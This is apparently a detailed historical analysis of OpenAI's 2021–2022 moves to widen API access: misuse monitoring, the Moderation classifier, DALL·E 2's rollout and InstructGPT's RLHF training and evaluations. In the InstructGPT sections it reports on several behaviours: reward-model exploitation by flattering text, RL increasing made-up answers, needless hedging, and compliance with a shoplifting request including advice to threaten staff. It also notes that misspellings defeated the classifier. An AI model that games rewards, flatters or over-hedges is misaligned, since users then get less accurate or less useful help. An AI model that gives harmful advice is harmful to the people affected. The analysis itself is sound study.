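In March 2022, Brundage, Agarwal, Adler, Leike and four colleagues published the fullest account of what OpenAI had learned from running the API. They wrote that OpenAI had ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

Most of their examples were of OpenAI's mistakes. Its staff had studied influence operations since before GPT-2, so they designed the first rules and detection systems around misleading political content. They later did the same for malware written with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Fake cures and racist role-playing, two of the abuses they later stopped, had been less prominent in their initial risk assessments.

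The mismatch is a good argument for releasing a model to a limited group before relying on predictions about it. It is weaker evidence that influence operations were rare, because a miracle cure is easier to recognise from the text alone than a covert political campaign. But OpenAI had built its first detection systems to look for political deception, so it should have been more likely to find that than fake medicine.

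The report's count of "hundreds" of people stopped is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers by November 2021, so it may have stopped around one in a hundred, but some of the people it stopped were probably users of customers' apps rather than developers. OpenAI did not say how long the abuse had lasted before it noticed, or how many cases came from outside complaints.

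According to the report, OpenAI had limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. Its staff came to think that short posts, which can make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

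OpenAI had a specific fear, tested a looser rule on a small scale, and revised its view, which is how evidence ought to change a rule. It simplified its guidelines for copywriting and articles in January 2022, possibly because of the pilot. But it did not publish how many customers took part, how it chose them, or how often they broke the rules. If it picked customers it trusted, the pilot could show that honest companies don't become propagandists when they are allowed to generate more text, but not what a propagandist would do.

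OpenAI admitted in the report that it had filtered GPT-3's training data weakly and had been slow to act where it had no clear policy. Both problems bear on whether it was ready for more users. It could not undo the weak filtering without retraining the model, and more users were bound to bring more cases that no rule covered. The new content guidelines were a partial remedy, and OpenAI said it had become better at revising its policies.

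The authors also claimed that their approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one. That is plausible, since they had closed abusive accounts, but they had no comparison to support it. They conceded that their internal studies of the API's social effects had often "raised more questions than answers". OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

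Altman, Brockman, Murati and Welinder all gave feedback on the report or related work. It is somewhat reassuring that these executives let safety staff publish embarrassing details. But anyone who had opposed ending the waiting list would probably not have said so in a document the executives would read.

### A classifier for harmful text

On 10 August 2022 OpenAI gave its customers a better filter, the Moderation endpoint. Developers send it text and receive scores for how likely the text is to be sexual, hateful or violent, or to promote self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that the service was free for checking text generated through OpenAI's API. Agarwal and Adler co-wrote the announcement, so people who had worked on policy and product safety helped to build the endpoint.

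Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how they trained it. They defined five broad categories (the four above plus harassment) and three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence. They then adapted a small GPT model to score each of the eight separately.

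The hard part was finding examples, because most customers were doing nothing wrong. The team started with public data and with harmful passages that they had GPT-3 write. After that, they improved the classifier in rounds:

1. They took a large random sample of customers' text and masked personal information.
2. The current classifier scored every sample.
3. They selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
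4. People labelled the selected texts, and the team trained the classifier again.

This method is called active learning. In one experiment, about 40% of the texts it selected contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random, so annotators spent far less time reading harmless text.

Judging a classifier of rare events requires both precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Suppose 90 of 100,000 texts promote self-harm, and a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 72 harmful texts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in fifteen will be right. Markov and colleagues combined precision and recall at every possible threshold for flagging into a single score. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores no higher than the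 share of harmful texts in the data.

They compared their classifier with Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit:

| Test | OpenAI's classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set: sexual | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI's public test set: hateful | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI's public test set: violent | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum: hateful | 0.91 | 0.88 |
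| Jigsaw's comments: threats | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Jigsaw's comments: toxic | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Each tool did well on data labelled by its own makers, partly because those labels followed the makers' definitions. The Stormfront result is more informative because neither company had labelled those posts, and it suggests a modest advantage for OpenAI.

Another experiment is the best evidence for learning from real customers. A version of the filter trained on public and synthetic text scored only 0.09 at detecting self-harm in customers' text. Adding 60,000 labelled samples from customers, which also covered the other categories, raised the score to 0.62. The score for hateful content rose from 0.55 to 0.84. OpenAI could hardly have built as good a filter without customers' text, but it may not have needed to give an account to everyone who wanted one.

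An early version of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful, and the team reduced such errors with invented sentences that used the same insults about people and about objects. Words such as "gay" could still raise the hate score, and misspellings could defeat the classifier. Only about 5% of its training texts were not in English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on other languages. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a later replacement, based on GPT-4o, that is more accurate, especially outside English.

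A larger gap was that the classifier had been trained without categories for spam, deception, political campaigning or malware, all of which OpenAI's rules banned. It might catch the racist role-playing described in March, but it would pass a polite advertisement for a fake cure. Public users also could not get a harassment score at launch, because that category still needed work.

The paper also reports statistics similar to those OpenAI had talked about sharing. In the random samples, 1.5% of texts were sexual, 0.5% violent and 0.2% hateful. Sexual content involving minors made up 0.24%. The experiment took only about 2,000 texts in each of three rounds, so that last figure probably represents fewer than twenty texts. The rates also measure undesired content rather than misuse, so a threat in a crime story would count as violence.

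### DALL·E 2 as a comparison

While OpenAI was loosening its controls on GPT-3, it was opening access to DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI took smaller steps with DALL·E 2 and gave more specific reasons for them.

| 2022 | Who could use it | Safeguards or evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| April | At most 400 people | Few enough images for people to review |
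| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Better text filters, and a low rate of violations |
| July | A million people invited from the waiting list, with extra images for sale | Blocks on likenesses of public figures, more accurate filters, and a way to make pictures of people more diverse |
| September | Anyone who signed up | Stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse |

The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts some of the early steps a month before they happened, but an archived copy of it (OpenAI, 2022) matches the dated announcements.

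Analytics India Magazine reports that OpenAI initially capped the DALL·E 2 preview at 400 people so that staff could review the images and study potential misuse. The cap may also have reflected a lesson from GPT-3. In an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a journalist recalls asking Agarwal in 2021 why scholars were still testing GPT-3 for bias while companies were already using it. She replied that OpenAI's strategy had been to do both in parallel, "and maybe that should change for future models". With DALL·E 2, outside experts looked for problems before the preview began. This change followed her remark and matched her suggestion, which is some evidence that she influenced it, though others at OpenAI may have had the same idea.

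At first, OpenAI asked DALL·E 2 users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. In June, it allowed them to share faces of people who do not exist, once it had added two measures against deceptive images, according to an email that Motherboard obtained. Early users' reports of biased images helped OpenAI test its method for reducing bias, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

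In May, when users had made more than 3 million images, OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed the accounts, which makes fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 of these images. This is more useful than "hundreds of actors" because it has a denominator, but it leaves out violations the systems missed. OpenAI had also chosen these users as trustworthy, so the rate could not predict how a million unvetted users would behave.

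OpenAI soon widened access much faster. Its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced the million invitations on 20 July, only two months after OpenAI had started admitting 1,000 people a week. By September, 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day, too many for people to inspect. The waiting list had lasted less than six months, compared with seventeen for GPT-3. OpenAI may have become better at widening access, but by September a waiting list also risked sending users to a competitor, because the start-up Stability AI had published the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion, in August. On 3 November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) announced that the model was open to developers.

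### How pre-launch review ended

OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval before launching applications on 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT came out, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies*. From 9 November, developers no longer had to register either. Press reports can give the impression that the review ended in March 2023. Gizmodo (2023), for example, quotes a tweet of 1 March in which Altman announced that "we've also removed our pre-launch review".

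OpenAI had been simplifying the process for months. In June 2022 it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. The registration form that fits the October rule asked for about two sentences and a short video. OpenAI told developers they could launch as soon as they had submitted it, provided they followed its policies and sent an identifier for each end user. The identifiers would help OpenAI trace abuse to one person instead of blaming a whole app. The form no longer asked developers to show how the product handled an inappropriate request.

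OpenAI replaced all this with "a combination of automated and manual methods" for finding violations. It expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. In another thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers recalled long delays under the old system and welcomed the speed of the new one. One worried about spending months on a product only to learn that he had misread the rules.

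In March 2023, OpenAI moved from judging app ideas on a form to investigating suspicious traffic. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year and that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process".

Experience supports part of this. Project December had operated for about a year without a review, and OpenAI says it found the private stories in AI Dungeon through monitoring. A developer can also behave well in a video and change the product later. Monitoring what an app does should catch more of these problems than reading a description of its intended use.

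The high approval rate is a poor reason, however. Developers had read the guidelines before applying, and reviewers asked some of them to change their products. A review process that deterred every spammer and got every dangerous app fixed would also approve nearly everything it received. Monitoring has a different weakness, because OpenAI can notice misuse only after it happens. That may be acceptable for spam, but less so for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user.

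Ending the queue also saved reviewers' time and, as TechCrunch pointed out, let OpenAI approve more apps while it was under pressure to make money. Safety staff may have welcomed the change if it freed them to investigate serious abuse. No public document names the person who proposed the change or records an objection to it.

### Whether the evidence came first

OpenAI decided to widen access before it had any evidence from customers, so that evidence could affect only the pace and the exceptions, and it seems to have affected some of these. Staff appear to have reconsidered the limits on length because of a test, and OpenAI added the ban on adult content because its tools were not good enough. The moderation classifier came out eleven weeks before developers could launch without approval, which is consistent with better detection having made that step possible.

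OpenAI published less to justify its two largest steps, ending the waiting list and ending mandatory review. It said it ended the waiting list because it was confident in its monitoring, but it gave no figures and did not describe the misuse it had found until three and a half months later. When it ended mandatory review, the classifier it had described publicly did not check for spam or deception, though it may have had other tools for those. Commercial interest would explain both steps without any new evidence, but not why OpenAI waited as long as it did. Most likely, managers wanted to widen access, and better monitoring helped persuade them, and perhaps the safety staff, that they could do so when they did.

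OpenAI's internal records could test that account:

| Unpublished record | Evidence probably led if | Justification probably came afterwards if |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for ending the waiting list and review | Staff set a required level of detection before seeing the results | Managers fixed the date first and then asked for supporting figures |
| Outcomes of reviews | Few apps needed changes, and refused apps were no worse than approved ones | Reviewers had often made dangerous apps safer |
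| Violations in random samples before and after each step | OpenAI checked the rate and was ready to reverse the step | Nobody measured it, or it rose and nothing happened |
| Time from first abuse to detection | It had fallen substantially before October 2022 | It improved only after review had ended |

Of these records, the plans would be the most useful for judging the influence of safety staff. A target date for ending the waiting list, followed by a written objection from Adler's team and then a later target date, would be clear evidence that the team had delayed a release.

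## Training and testing InstructGPT

The alignment team set out to change how GPT-3 itself responded to requests. OpenAI's reviews and filters controlled only what people could do with the model. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the project, and Paul Christiano and Amanda Askell worked on it before they left the company. Agarwal, a policy researcher, and Welinder, from the product side, were also co-authors. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented the result, InstructGPT, as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product.

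### Why GPT-3 continued an instruction instead of obeying it

OpenAI illustrated the problem with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests, for explanations of the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

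GPT-3's reply makes sense as a prediction, because a request to explain something to a small child could easily come from a list of similar exercises. Leike told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

A user could often get a sensible explanation out of the same model by putting a few questions and answers at the top of the prompt, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. OpenAI described the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by wording a prompt carefully.

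### The prompts and the people who judged the answers

The team needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 any. The team therefore asked contractors to invent tasks, basing some on uses that people had described when they applied for the API. It trained a first model on these tasks and offered it to customers as a beta in January 2021. The instructions that customers then typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, became the main source of prompts for later versions.

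OpenAI alerted customers that it might train on what they typed. The team removed personal information, took at most about 200 prompts from each organisation, and left out text from customers' finished products. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

About 40 contractors, or labellers, wrote and judged answers. The team found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked the model's answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The team looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. It used these thresholds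 as a guide and made the final choice by judgement.

Of the nineteen labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, but the team did not publish the rates. Geo.tv's *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) profiles Alexej Savreux, whose name is on the InstructGPT team's list of labellers, but the $15 rate is for work on ChatGPT, so it is only weak evidence of what InstructGPT labellers earned.

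The team told labellers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for the final tests, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

### Demonstrations and rankings

The training had three stages, each with its own data:

| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
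|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first figure overstates how varied the demonstrations were, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by combining it with different sample answers.

In the first stage, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations. The model was still trained to predict the next word, but the text was now an instruction followed by a person's answer, so an answer became the most likely continuation of an instruction. However, demonstrations are slow to write, and they don't show the model which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

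The second stage supplies that signal. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. The team then trains a second model, the reward model, to score each answer to a prompt with a single number, higher for answers that labellers prefer. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. The team found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable, and using it would have taken far more computing power.

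A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred, and y_l the answer that lost.
- r is the reward model's score, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters, which training adjusts.
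- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- E means the average over the labellers' comparisons. The fraction in front stops a prompt with nine answers from counting for more than a prompt with four.

The formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that the labeller will prefer the first. Suppose the reward model scores the explanation of the Moon landing for a child at 1.5 and the list of further requests at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that the labeller will prefer the explanation is 73%. If she does, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If she prefers the list, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the parameters much more. Training on all the pairs raises the scores of the answers labellers prefer relative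 to the ones they reject.

In an experiment with five groups of labellers, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from, and 70% of those made by a group they had not seen. Two labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so the models could hardly have done much better.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward

In the third stage, the reward model stands in for the labellers, so the language model can practise on far more answers than 40 people could read. The team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in rounds:

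1. The language model writes an answer to each of 512 customer prompts.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates the score that each answer could be expected to get.
4. PPO makes the words of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable. It limits how far a single round can shift these probabilities, since a large jump based on a few answers could ruin the model.

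The team ran this for about 256,000 answers, or 500 rounds.

A model that trains only for a high score will exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model has seen ordinary answers, and its scores for strange ones may be meaningless, so the language model could drift into odd text that scores well and that no person would like. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations. It also added a third term, which kept the model practising on GPT-3's original training text. PPO therefore maximised:

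objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(t) ]

- φ stands for the parameters of the language model in training, and π_RL(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer. SFT is short for supervised fine-tuning, the first stage.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- β, set at 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty.
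- t is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ, set at 27.8, controls how much that text counts.
- The first E is an average over customers' prompts and the model's own answers, the second over the original text.

The penalty can change which answer training favours. In an invented example, two answers are each 100 tokens long. The first scores 1.5, and the new model makes each of its tokens about 10% more probable than the starting model did. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 10, so the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the net score is 1.3. The second answer is a string of flattering phrases that the reward model overrates at 1.8. The new model makes each of its tokens about 50% more probable, so the logarithm is about 40, the penalty is 0.8, and the net score is 1.0, which is lower than the first answer's.

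Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β, the strength of the penalty, set to 0 or 2. The best ratings came at around 0.01 to 0.02. Putting a minus sign in front of r would reverse the reward, repeating an earlier accident at OpenAI.

Later researchers found ways to shorten the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

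Training InstructGPT took far less computation than training GPT-3. AI developers measure this in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. The largest InstructGPT took 4.9 for the first stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. These figures exclude the labellers' wages and the team's many trial runs, though the team considered the cost of the whole effort a fraction of GPT-3's.

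### What the labellers preferred

The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) described InstructGPT only as a much smaller program than GPT-3, which gave some readers a different impression of its size.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with examples that got it to follow instructions, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to write the best set of examples.

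Labelers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The team's main chart shows this indirectly, by plotting how often labelers preferred each model's outputs to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone. The small model did better because it usually attempted the task, not because it had more knowledge than GPT-3.

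These comparisons could have favoured InstructGPT, because most of the test prompts came from people already using an early version of it. The team therefore repeated the comparisons with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and got similar results. New labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. However, they were recruited through the same two companies, so they were probably more like the original labellers than like the public. In every test, labellers had to guess what the customer had wanted.

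The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic tasks tend to be questions with a checkable answer, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The labellers' preference is good evidence that training on real customers' prompts improved the model.

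Long Ouyang, the first author, told Scale (2022) that money could be better spent on human feedback than on computing power. Scale sells human feedback data and had supplied some of the labellers, but the comparison between the smallest InstructGPT and GPT-3 supports him, at least for the kinds of request customers were sending.

### Invented facts and common falsehoods

InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that in tasks where the answer should come entirely from a text the user supplies, such as summarising an article, labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. OpenAI's announcement gave a lower figure for InstructGPT, 17%.

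OpenAI also reported in the announcement that the model trained only on demonstrations invented information in just 8% of its answers. Reinforcement learning therefore made this problem worse, even though labellers preferred the resulting model. Length may partly explain the difference, since the team suspected that the demonstration model wrote very short or broken answers in another test, and short answers have less room for invention. Even so, the result suggests that training a model to please its judges can make it less accurate.

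TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI reported that the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 22% to 41%, combining all model sizes. Other models had judged these answers, and two of the test's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, told the team that the automatic scores exaggerated the gain. When people judged the answers, the improvement was small but statistically significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

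The March 2022 version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claimed that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The later conference version claims only "more often", which is all that the human ratings support.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. With ordinary questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 25% on the automatic evaluation and the largest InstructGPT model scored 69%. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the scores were 24% and 32%. InstructGPT often followed this instruction, and the test counts that reply as uninformative. For a customer who needs reliable answers, declining to answer could be an improvement.

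### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the team gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences and scored the models' endings with Perspective, the moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw, on which lower scores are better. The team ran the test three times: with no instruction, with a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with a request to use biased and offensive language.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
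|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

*Average toxicity of the 175-billion-parameter models.*

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, by the team's estimate. When asked for offensive language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Labellers' ratings confirmed the first two results. The training had made toxicity easier to increase or decrease through instructions, so whether it made the model safer depended on who wrote them.

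OpenAI's announcement was less complete. Its results table lists toxicity scores of 0.233 for GPT-3 and 0.196 for InstructGPT. These scores come from the respectful condition, and the table doesn't mention that InstructGPT's advantage disappeared when the prompt didn't ask for respectful output. The text under the table does warn, in general terms, that InstructGPT might be easier to misuse.

The tests for bias used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model with no preference gives both sentences the same probability. The team measured this with entropy:

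H = −Σ P log₂ P

Here P is the share of probability that goes to each sentence. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72. InstructGPT's averages differed negligibly from those of the largest GPT-3. On Winogender, a test of gender and occupations, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, they averaged 0.410 and 0.413.

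When the team asked for respectful language, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.696 and 0.243, meaning it became more biased on this measure. The measure is crude because it shows how strongly a model prefers one sentence over another, but not whether it prefers the stereotyped one. The team thought an instruction might make the model more certain of everything. That possibility weakens the evidence that asking for respectful language increased bias, but the results don't show that it reduced bias either.

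The labellers also checked answers to customers' prompts for sexual content, violence, and insults to protected groups. Both models produced such content too rarely for the team to find a significant difference.

### The cost on academic tests

Reinforcement learning on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. The team called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers might avoid a safety method that made their models less capable. They used the third term of the objective to remedy this.

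| Test, without examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Without the original text | With it (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need some arithmetic | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible ending | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

*Scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. Higher is better.*

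Mixing in the original text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. It did little for DROP unless the prompts contained worked examples, in which case the score rose from 27.8 to 33.3, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. A stronger penalty for drifting was no substitute, since multiplying β by a hundred in the smallest model did not repair the damage.

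OpenAI's claim that it did not have to "compromise on GPT-3's capabilities" was too strong, given the results on DROP and translation. The team was more careful in its research paper, writing that more work was needed to remove the remaining losses. Most customers probably had little reason to care, since few asked for anything like DROP.

### Whose preferences the model learned

The InstructGPT team said it had taught the model the preferences of a particular group, and rejected the description researchers often give of this kind of training, that it teaches a model human values. Paid labellers chose between answers, following instructions the researchers had written and asking them about difficult cases. Customers determined what the model practised on. For most of the project, they came from OpenAI's waiting list, which had started with the company's own employees and so leaned towards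 people in their networks.

The researchers' instructions to labellers could have unintended effects on the model. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The team suspected that it had caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain answers, which taught the reward model to score caution highly and the language model to produce it even where it was useless.

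The method also handled disagreement among labellers poorly. To save money, the team usually had only one person judge each set of answers, so it often could not tell whether labellers disagreed. If most labellers find a joke harmless but the few who belong to the group it mocks do not, the reward model will tend to reflect the majority's view. The team acknowledged that the minority's view should sometimes count for more, but its method could not give it more weight.

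### A model that follows harmful instructions

The team wrote that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. One example was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. As with the Moon landing prompt, GPT-3 continued with similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice that included bribing or threatening an employee.

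GPT-3's unhelpfulness had accidentally made careless or unskilled misuse somewhat harder. This was only a weak barrier, since McGuffie and Newhouse had needed just a few lines of sample text to make GPT-3 write propaganda, but InstructGPT removed the need for even that much skill. The team acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to use for misinformation or abuse.

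This behaviour followed from the decision to put helpfulness first in the training data. The team thought the same method would work if labellers were asked to reward refusals, but left this for later versions. One reason was that whether a request is harmful depends on the product. Somebody building a filter, for example, may need a model to write insults for the filter to learn from. The other was that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. Both difficulties are real, but a question about shoplifting was hardly a borderline case.

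Because the model did not refuse requests, OpenAI had to rely on its other safeguards. When it announced InstructGPT in January 2022, OpenAI promised to keep reviewing applications before they went live, filtering unsafe text and monitoring for misuse. It stopped requiring the reviews nine months later.

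## Making InstructGPT the default model

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API. Customers had already been able to choose it for a year. Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment team, called this the first use of alignment techniques in "a real product" in MIT Technology Review's *The new version of GPT-3 is much better behaved*.

### A year as an option

OpenAI had offered the first version of InstructGPT as a beta alongside GPT-3 in January 2021. Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before the switch. OpenAI's notice to developers, reproduced in Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*, cited "overwhelmingly positive feedback". The traffic figure is better evidence because it reflects what customers did. It may understate how many preferred InstructGPT, since customers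 with working products had good reason not to change them, but it could overstate the number if a few large customers accounted for much of the traffic.

OpenAI's safety staff wrote in March 2022 that the company had checked InstructGPT for "any safety degradations" before deploying it. OpenAI did not say what result would have stopped the switch or who would have decided.

The main change for customers was that they could type a request without the examples GPT-3 had often needed. This also left more room for other material in the prompt, which has a maximum length.

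InstructGPT also saved customers money, because OpenAI charged for every token they sent or received. Suppose a shop uses davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, to answer customers' emails. Each request contains 800 tokens of examples and a 100-token email, and the reply takes another 100. At the 2021 price of about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, each reply costs 6 cents. If an InstructGPT model of the same size and price needs no examples, the cost falls to 1.2 cents. If the InstructGPT version of the smaller curie can do the job, at a tenth of davinci's price, the cost falls to 0.12 cents, a fiftieth of the original. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New GPT3 Impressive Capabilities*, estimated that a skilled customer might cut costs by a factor of 10 to 50. It argued that this made new kinds of business affordable, since davinci could cost hundreds of dollars per user per month.

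OpenAI kept selling access to the original GPT-3 models, although it did not recommend them. It retired them on 4 January 2024, along with the early InstructGPT models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. Until then, a spammer could use whichever model he preferred, so the new default did little to prevent deliberate misuse. It was more likely to benefit honest customers who never thought about which model to use.

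### The models customers got

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the announcement that the new default models in the API were updated versions of those in its research paper. It had trained them on the same human feedback using a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

OpenAI did so in late 2022, in documentation called *Model index for researchers*. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the index's descriptions of two of the models, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces how OpenAI built each model from earlier ones.

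| Model | When customers got it | How OpenAI trained it |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (the original GPT-3) | June 2020 | Predicting the next word |
| First InstructGPT beta | January 2021 | Fine-tuning on answers written by people |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022, as the default | Fine-tuning on answers written by people and on models' top-rated answers |
| text-davinci-002 | Later in 2022 | The same method, starting from a newer model trained on code |
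| text-davinci-003 | End of November 2022 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a reward model |

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 FeedME. Existing models wrote answers, labellers rated their overall quality from 1 to 7, and OpenAI kept only those with a 7. It then fine-tuned the new model to imitate these answers and the human-written ones. If labellers gave a 7 to two answers out of ten, the model learned only from those two. With PPO, it would have learned from all ten and become less likely to produce the bad ones.

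The published test results therefore describe different models from the ones most customers used, and OpenAI gave no separate figures for text-davinci-001 in its announcement. In the paper, the model trained only on demonstrations invented facts less often than the one trained with PPO, so customers may have got a model that was less appealing than the PPO model but more accurate.

Few people noticed the footnote. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, had spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF caused odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, and nobody had corrected the mistake. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus apologised for spreading it. Leike said the top-rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with PPO, the default model could have learned their behaviour by imitating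 their answers. OpenAI did not specify which models it had used.

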